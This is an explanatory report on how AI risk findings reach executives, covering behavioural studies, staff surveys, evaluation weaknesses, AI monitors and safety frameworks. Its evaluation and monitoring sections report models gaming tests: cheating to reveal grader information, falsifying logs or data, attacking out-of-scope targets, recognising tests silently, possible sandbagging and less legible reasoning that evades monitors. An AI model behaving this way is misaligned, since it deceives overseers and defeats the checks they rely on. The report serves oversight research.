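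The same mistake shows up outside the laboratory. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 films, some of which distributors had withheld from critics before release. Withholding a film was associated with 10–30% higher box-office revenue in the United States, after allowing for other differences between the films, which suggests that filmgoers did not take it as a bad sign. A chief executive has more time and expertise than a filmgoer, but may have less reason to suspect colleagues than a filmgoer has to suspect a studio.

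### Near misses that look like successes

Executives can also misread news that does reach them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who failed.

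In another of their tasks, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same probability of damage to work from. They seem to have accepted that probability but felt safer anyway. An executive could read an accurate risk estimate and discount it because the last three models with similar estimates caused no harm.

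The way a near miss is described affects how cautious people are afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin used stories about hurricanes to compare two kinds of near miss. Participants became less cautious when the story suggested that people had escaped harm, but more cautious when it made plain how close they had come to it. Much of this evidence comes from the same group of researchers, so independent replications would be useful.

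The invented company from the first section also had a near miss, in the four tasks that ended when the simulated server crashed. The same logs could be summarized as "The model failed four more tasks" or as "The model would probably have got in if our server had stayed up." The experiments suggest that an executive would become less cautious after reading the first summary and more cautious after reading the second.

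### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the chooser still got $6 or $5 but did not know which option was better for the stranger, and could find out for free by clicking a button. Taking the $6 was equally likely to hurt or help the stranger. About 44% did not click. When the $6 option hurt the stranger, 63% took it, compared with about a quarter in the first version.

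Many researchers have since repeated or varied this experiment, making deliberate ignorance one of the better-replicated findings on how people receive bad news. *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (2023), combined the results from more than 6,000 participants. On average, 40% avoided the information, and people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could avoid it.

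The game also blurs the distinction between executives who don't know and executives who know and go ahead, because an executive can choose not to find out. An executive who suspects that the full test results would make a release hard to defend can read the summary and skip the appendix. Afterwards, it will look as though the information failed to reach them. But in the game, the chooser's ignorance hurt only the stranger, while an AI disaster could also harm the executive and their family.

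Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance than when it was the default. Executives might therefore find it harder to avoid full results that arrive automatically than results they have to request.

### Surveys of AI company staff

Good surveys of whether AI company staff know and trust their internal reporting channels are scarce. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) draws on a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, which companies answered rather than their staff. Even a company that describes its channel accurately may not know whether staff would dare to use it.

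The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former insiders at AI companies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many of them don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing channels. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them, rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be unusually worried or dissatisfied. AIWI is also campaigning for companies to publish their policies, which may bias its account, though it reports an "okay" impression of the system in at least one company.

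AIWI has also worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers barriers to speaking up, channels for disclosure and how companies evaluate concerns. To exclude outsiders, AIWI recruits through specific routes and includes questions that only someone inside these companies could easily answer. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which should encourage honesty but will make it harder to tell whether the problems are concentrated in one company. AIWI plans to publish a report.

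*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers in a Movchan Agency survey had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. Those fears are plausible, but the 82% figure should be treated with great caution. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a broad term, and without the sample size and recruitment method, readers can infer little from the figure about frontier companies.

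Executives may not realise that staff are holding back. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers a survey of 2,400 people by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, while 90% of executives thought staff were comfortable doing so. The respondents worked at companies that use AI, not ones that build frontier models, but the gap is what one would expect if employees who are afraid to report problems don't tell executives about that fear either.

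Doctoral research described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* found that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting. The researchers plan to test this in a larger survey.

### Are AI company staff different?

Staff at frontier companies have more money at stake than the participants in these studies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those dismissed could lose lucrative future payouts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may also censor themselves if everyone at the company benefits from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. An engineer whose warning delays a release would then cost their colleagues money too.

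People who work at frontier AI companies are in demand, so they should fear losing a job less than most employees do. But a new employer may not replace lost equity, and there are few frontier companies to move between. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers 15 other industries, found that whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43–57% of cases. Those cases include only people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others kept quiet.

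The biggest difference is how openly AI staff talk about catastrophe. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of AI companies and has published 12 of them, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Neither group shows what share of staff are worried, but both make it hard to believe that everyone is too frightened to speak.

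Some of this concern clearly reaches executives. The Irish Times spoke to a dozen employees across AI companies, and six said some workers were urging senior executives to pause development. Two people who attended an OpenAI staff meeting said Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Executives, including those who continue development, have therefore heard the general warning that AI is dangerous.

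The studies give more reason to worry about whether specific findings reach executives than about whether general warnings do. Someone who calls for the whole industry to slow down blames no particular colleague and joins many others. Someone who reports that last week's cyber test missed something may be a lone junior engineer with incomplete data, and the report may embarrass the team that ran the test. The same person might find it easier to ask Altman for a pause than to tell their own manager about the test.

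## Studies of what AI evaluations miss

Even if the junior engineer reports last week's cyber test and every manager passes the result on unchanged, the executive may get the wrong idea of the model, because the test measured it badly or because an accurate summary of the result fits more than one conclusion. Most of the known errors make models look safer than they are, though some do the opposite.

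### How hard the testers tried

A low score can mean that a model is incapable or that the testers failed to bring out its full ability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example from a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the change of tester made ten times as much difference as the change of model.

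A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score with several attempts, it got about 0.72. A model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 80% of the time. Whether the higher score is the right one to use for a given danger depends on how easily someone can tell which attempt worked. A hacker can see immediately which of ten attacks worked, but someone with ten AI-written laboratory protocols may need weeks to find out which one works.

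The largest gap in Stein-Perlman's post is between Meta's cyber test results and those of other researchers, who repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised performance on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model did turn out to lack dangerous cyber capabilities, so the company's conclusion was correct even though its test was bad. Stein-Perlman calls the post's examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

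Elicitation still affects test results in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Irregular, an AI security company, did not see Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, which work on parts of a problem in parallel, and after 41 hours it had a working attack on the official release of a widely used browser. The targets differed, so the extra elicitation may not fully explain the different results. But an executive who had seen only Irregular's results might have concluded that Astra was below the Critical threshold.

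Outsiders can rarely check how hard a company tried to elicit a model's capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that none of the reports described the elicitation conditions well. Executives can ask their own staff about these conditions, but only if they know that the conditions could change the result.

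### Tests that are too easy or too short

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do, and OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests for this reason. If a company keeps using such a test, its executives can see the same perfect score for two models with very different abilities.

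The 100% may also be too high, because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead attacked through a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

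Results from short tests depend more on chance. The model in the invented company solved 21 of 40 tasks, or 53%. If those tasks are a random sample of the networks it might attack, its true success rate could be from about 37% to 68%. If a new model solved 24, luck could easily explain the difference. A short test is enough when the gap between two models is large. For example, in a 22-task test of breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra succeeded ten times and Sol once.

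### Models that recognise a test

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to check may behave differently in ordinary use.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) measured how often OpenAI's model o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intended. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. The share of alignment tests in which o3 made this remark rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of training, although that training included no alignment tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. That is reassuring for dangerous-capability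 evaluations, though o3 did reason more about grading and oversight in both kinds of test.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, the share of runs in which it did so fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between an earlier stretch of training and release. The share with written reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar problem with its model Mythos 5, which often recognised tests but did not always say so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi predicts that future Claude models will get better at recognising tests and mention it less, but agrees with Anthropic that this has not yet distorted the results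 much.

Apollo's tests of Astra show how an accurate slide could mislead an executive. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, so a slide could truthfully report a fall from 36% to 0.17%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. If the slide omits that conclusion, the executive will see a large improvement in alignment that the tests did not establish.

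A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope in simulated cyber exercises, and that it often considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks such targets only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about how it behaves in real use.

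One partial check is to exclude the cases in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI did this when it compared serious misbehaviour by Astra and Sol in a simulation of its own coding work, and Astra still showed less of it by about the same margin. But the check doesn't exclude cases where Astra recognised the test and wrote nothing about it. A model could also underperform deliberately, and its score would then understate what it can do.

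### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's usual measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

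| How METR treated cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives an estimate of nearly seven working weeks, although Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the longest tasks take a person about a day. Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval.

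An executive who heard only "11 hours" would place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, while one who heard only "over 270 hours" might want to stop the release. METR considers none of the figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that Sol did not depart much from the trend, which is part of what the test was meant to establish.

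METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, was less uncertain. It was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for Sol when the cheating is left out.

Sometimes the scoring rule hardly matters. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its answers on a web-browsing test in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Unless a report gives the score under each rule, an executive can't tell whether the rule made little difference, as it did here, or a larger one, as it did for Sol.

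The cheating itself can also be a finding. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. Someone worried about cyberattacks might learn more from this behavior than from any of the three time horizons.

### A different version from the one in use

Outside testers often receive a model before the company has finished it. Apollo, for example, had a near-final version of Astra. METR, however, had the final version of Sol, along with a "railfree" version that lacked some of the model's usual refusals.

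Which version of a model testers should use depends on what they want to learn. They need the model without its safeguards to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and the product as the company sells it to find out what an ordinary customer could do. An executive can easily mistake accurate findings about one for findings about the other.

Astra scored above or below OpenAI's warning level on one biology test depending on how the company counted refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, and the warning level is 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63% (38 correct answers) when refusals counted as wrong and 90% (54) when they counted as correct. If it had answered the 16 questions it refused and got them right as often as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the warning level. OpenAI published both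 the 63% and the 90%. A summary with only the 63% would have been accurate but would have understated Astra's knowledge.

Testers can also test the wrong version of the software. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that the copy being tested lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. If nobody had checked, the report to executives would have described a browser that was easier to break into than the one people use.

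The product may also change after the tests. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, it added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent may have opportunities that a model in a short test does not, so executives need to know which product was tested.

### A biology trial with two fair summaries

Few studies have measured whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless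 stand-in. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. With only nine successes in total, chance could have reversed it, since two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

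The researchers planned the trial expecting much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggested that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range is consistent with AI making novices anywhere from less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

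One manager could tell the chief executive that a randomised trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI, and another could say that the same trial did not rule out an uplift as large as 2.6 times. Both summaries would be fair. An executive who wants proof of danger before delaying a release will prefer the first, and one who wants proof of safety before allowing it will prefer the second. A better summary, still short enough for a slide, would be "No clear effect with 2025 models, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling."

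The trial indicates that a tenfold effect is very unlikely for those models and users. It also suggests that written tests can exaggerate the danger, because models that outperformed experts on biology questions gave novices modest help in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The newest models in the trial date from August 2025. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers for some tasks, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. However, people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes for the researchers to check.

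### Do companies explain why their results indicate safety?

Stein-Perlman's main criticism in June 2025 was that AI companies published test results and concluded that their models were safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 did very well on one biology test and matched or beat experts on three others. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain why o3 fell short of that or what result would change that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

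Internal reports may contain reasoning that companies don't publish, but if the staff never wrote down what would count as dangerous, neither executives nor the public can check their conclusion.

None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed reply, but OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra answers much of the criticism on biology. It gives a warning level for each of the four tests of whether a model could help a novice, and explains where each level comes from.

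| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% (about the 80th percentile of experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% (80th percentile of experts) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

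Three of the four adjusted scores are above the warning level, so OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, though it says laboratory studies could change this conclusion. OpenAI therefore has to show that the safeguards work, which requires different evidence from arguing that the model is harmless.

OpenAI doesn't explain why beating most experts on written questions means that a model can help a novice in a laboratory, and the biology trial gives reason to doubt it. For the more serious Critical level, OpenAI used four other biology tests and found Astra below the warning level on all of them. It set three of those warning levels partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult.

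OpenAI gives less explanation for AI self-improvement. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. The card's text doesn't give the threshold or the reason for it, so Stein-Perlman's criticism still applies here.

Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is reasonable if Anthropic judged Mythos 5 correctly, but if it did not, the error carries over to every model it clears by comparison with Mythos 5. Stein-Perlman raised a similar objection in 2025, when Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet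 4 was less capable than Opus 4. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also states that the model is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. That claim is more useful to an executive, who can ask them whether they agree.

### AI monitors as a reporting link

Companies also monitor models in use. A researcher who analysed the Hugging Face attack says in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* that AI agents generate too much activity for humans to monitor realistically without more AI. OpenAI now has AI monitors check all of Astra's work with software tools, including during training and tests. Its internal monitors alert people who can stop the work, so the first report of a problem may come from an AI system.

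If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, reading them all at one minute each would take about 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, a monitor rated each of Astra's tasks from 0 to 4 for misbehaviour. It gave 0.063% of them a 3 and 13.6% a 1 or a 2. At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, which a team could read, and about 136,000 minor ones, which it probably could not. So whether anyone looks at a problem may depend on whether the monitor rates it 2 or 3.

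Executives also see the monitor's ratings as statistics. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol in this simulation, 34 compared with 73 in 54,218 tasks. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra's chains of thought contain less of the evidence that monitors need. At hypothetical detection rates of 90% for Sol's serious misbehaviour and 42% for Astra's, both models would have misbehaved about 81 times, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from worse detection. Such a steep fall in detection seems unlikely, since Astra also did better than Sol in tests that checked its actions directly, but the real improvement could still be smaller than the reported one.

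Astra's reasoning is less informative mainly because Astra writes less of it, and sometimes none, but also because of how it is worded. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete as set, Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a constraint. Astra often described a similar workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, which made it harder for the monitor to spot. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. The effect is much like organisational filtering.

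AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. Outside users have to rely on AI-written summaries instead of the full chain of thought, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI had intended to use the summaries for monitoring in its own cyber tests. Vague summaries are harder to notice than missing ones because readers may mistake them for clean results.

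Monitors given only a model's actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, and OpenAI expects them to catch many highly destructive actions without the chain of thought. Access to the chain of thought matters most when deliberate misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake, for example when a model does poor work on safety research. If the monitors report nothing, an executive can be more confident that no agent has deleted a database than that none has quietly skewed an experiment.

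OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. According to Axios, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts will keep getting harder. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear OpenAI's use of a design called looped Transformers in Astra will encourage competitors to go further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI disputes that the design made Astra's reasoning less transparent, but says that if future models decline as Astra did, it will probably soon have much less confidence in its current monitors' ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

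## What company safety documents say about thresholds and who is told

A company's safety framework should specify who sees its test results and what happens next. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks are promises about procedure, so they are better evidence of how a warning is supposed to reach executives than of whether it does.

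### How a finding moves through OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the whole process by which information gets from a test to the board. The table lists the main steps and shows where they require judgement.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI adds outside testers if it thinks a model needs them, "when available and feasible" |
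| Who writes the assessment? | Staff, in one report on capabilities and another on safeguards | Staff choose which "noteworthy observations" to include |
| Who may challenge it? | The Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for more tests | The group "may opt" to consult independent experts |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership | Leaders can reject the group's recommendation |
| What is the board's part? | Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions | "Oversight" could mean reading every report or hearing a summary |

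In the invented company, the crashed servers would belong among the noteworthy observations. But they would appear in the report only if whoever compiled it knew about them and thought they mattered.

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, so the people who challenge an assessment are colleagues of those who decide. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, but the company would count the downsides of a delay twice if the advisers allowed for them in their recommendation and the executives allowed for them again in their decision.

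OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. An engineer whose result of 21 out of 40 had been buried could ask for the summary, find 9 out of 40 in it, and object. This works only if the summary includes the score and the engineer is willing to ask.

It's harder to tell what the board learns. In an update for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board committee it set up in May 2024 oversees "major model releases". Presumably someone decides which releases are major before the committee hears about them.

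Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, centres on Risk Reports. It covers what these reports should contain, how the company may redact them for publication, and how outsiders review them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

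Briefing people outside the management chain lets them question a report before relying on it. How much this helps depends on who briefs them, since trustees who rely on the chief executive's summary know no more than a board that relies on the same summary. An outside reviewer with access to the test logs could find a problem that nobody had suspected.

### What the thresholds mean

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so a team whose model has broken into two hardened systems has to decide whether two is enough.

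Other thresholds are more precise but have their own problems. For OpenAI, one sign that a model is Critical for AI self-improvement is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. No one could report this with confidence until those months had passed. OpenAI calls the speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier but much vaguer one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

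A test score that reaches OpenAI's warning level indicates only that the model may have reached a threshold. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so an executive can't check a finding just by comparing the score with the warning level.

The size of the harm covered also varies between documents. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An accident that killed 100 people would count under the second document but not the first, so an executive who hears that a model poses a "severe risk" needs to ask which definition the speaker is using.

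An executive may hear that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the company "cannot rule out" that it has. Concluding that a model has not crossed may take much less evidence than concluding that it has, which requires positive evidence of the capability. If a model stays below the preset scores on automated tests, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The inquiry could therefore end because the tests failed to draw out what the model can do.

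A company could say it "cannot rule out" a danger either because the model is dangerous or because the test is too weak to show that it is safe. Suppose the invented company had set its warning level at 60% of tasks. The model solved 21 of 40 tasks, or 53%, which is below that level, but its true success rate could be as high as about 68%. The company could have ruled out 60% with the same confidence only if the model had solved 17 or fewer. It could accurately describe the actual result as "below the threshold" or as "cannot rule out", and executives would probably react very differently to the two descriptions.

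OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". This prevents a weak test from clearing a model, but it also means that models with proven and merely possible abilities get the same label. Executives who have seen several precautionary labels might take less notice of one based on proof, unless the report they receive makes the difference clear.

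### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI made two of these findings about its model Astra in less than a month. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High after similar tests. The worrying result seems to have moved quickly through the company, but this may not be typical, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack.

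Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After 7 August, the company paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and allowed the rest to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some training and evaluation of Astra met the requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

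People could reasonably disagree about whether this followed the rule. In OpenAI's favour, the finding was still only "cannot rule out", and the company had specified stricter controls for Astra. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. An employee who thought the company was breaking the rule could report this through an internal channel, but the rule's wording alone would not be enough to establish whether they were right.

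By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Besides the browser attack described in the previous section, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test on known ones, and had taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is less clear that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems, because the published examples cover only a few pieces of software. OpenAI considered all the evidence together and chose the more cautious classification.

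In the same post, OpenAI announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The framework treats the model's abilities and the adequacy of the safeguards as separate questions. The post doesn't show whether OpenAI's advisers settled the question of abilities first, or whether any of them disagreed.

Public announcements show when OpenAI told outsiders, which may be well after executives found out. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding on Astra. Executives may already have known of that finding by then, or they may have approved the restart on the weaker finding from 7 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI declined on 1 September to give a time frame for broad release. It released the model two days later.

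The system card has the same limitation. OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's card on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, because it had updated some of the alignment tests. The executives who approved the launch can't have seen the results from the new versions.

OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical, so once one model has that rating, executives also learn less from seeing it on the next. In November 2026, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped researchers develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. An executive who was given only the level would not know how far GPT-6 Cyber had moved beyond Astra.

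### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

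| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. The gap between this score and the median is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, many companies could write much better reporting rules without waiting for new research.

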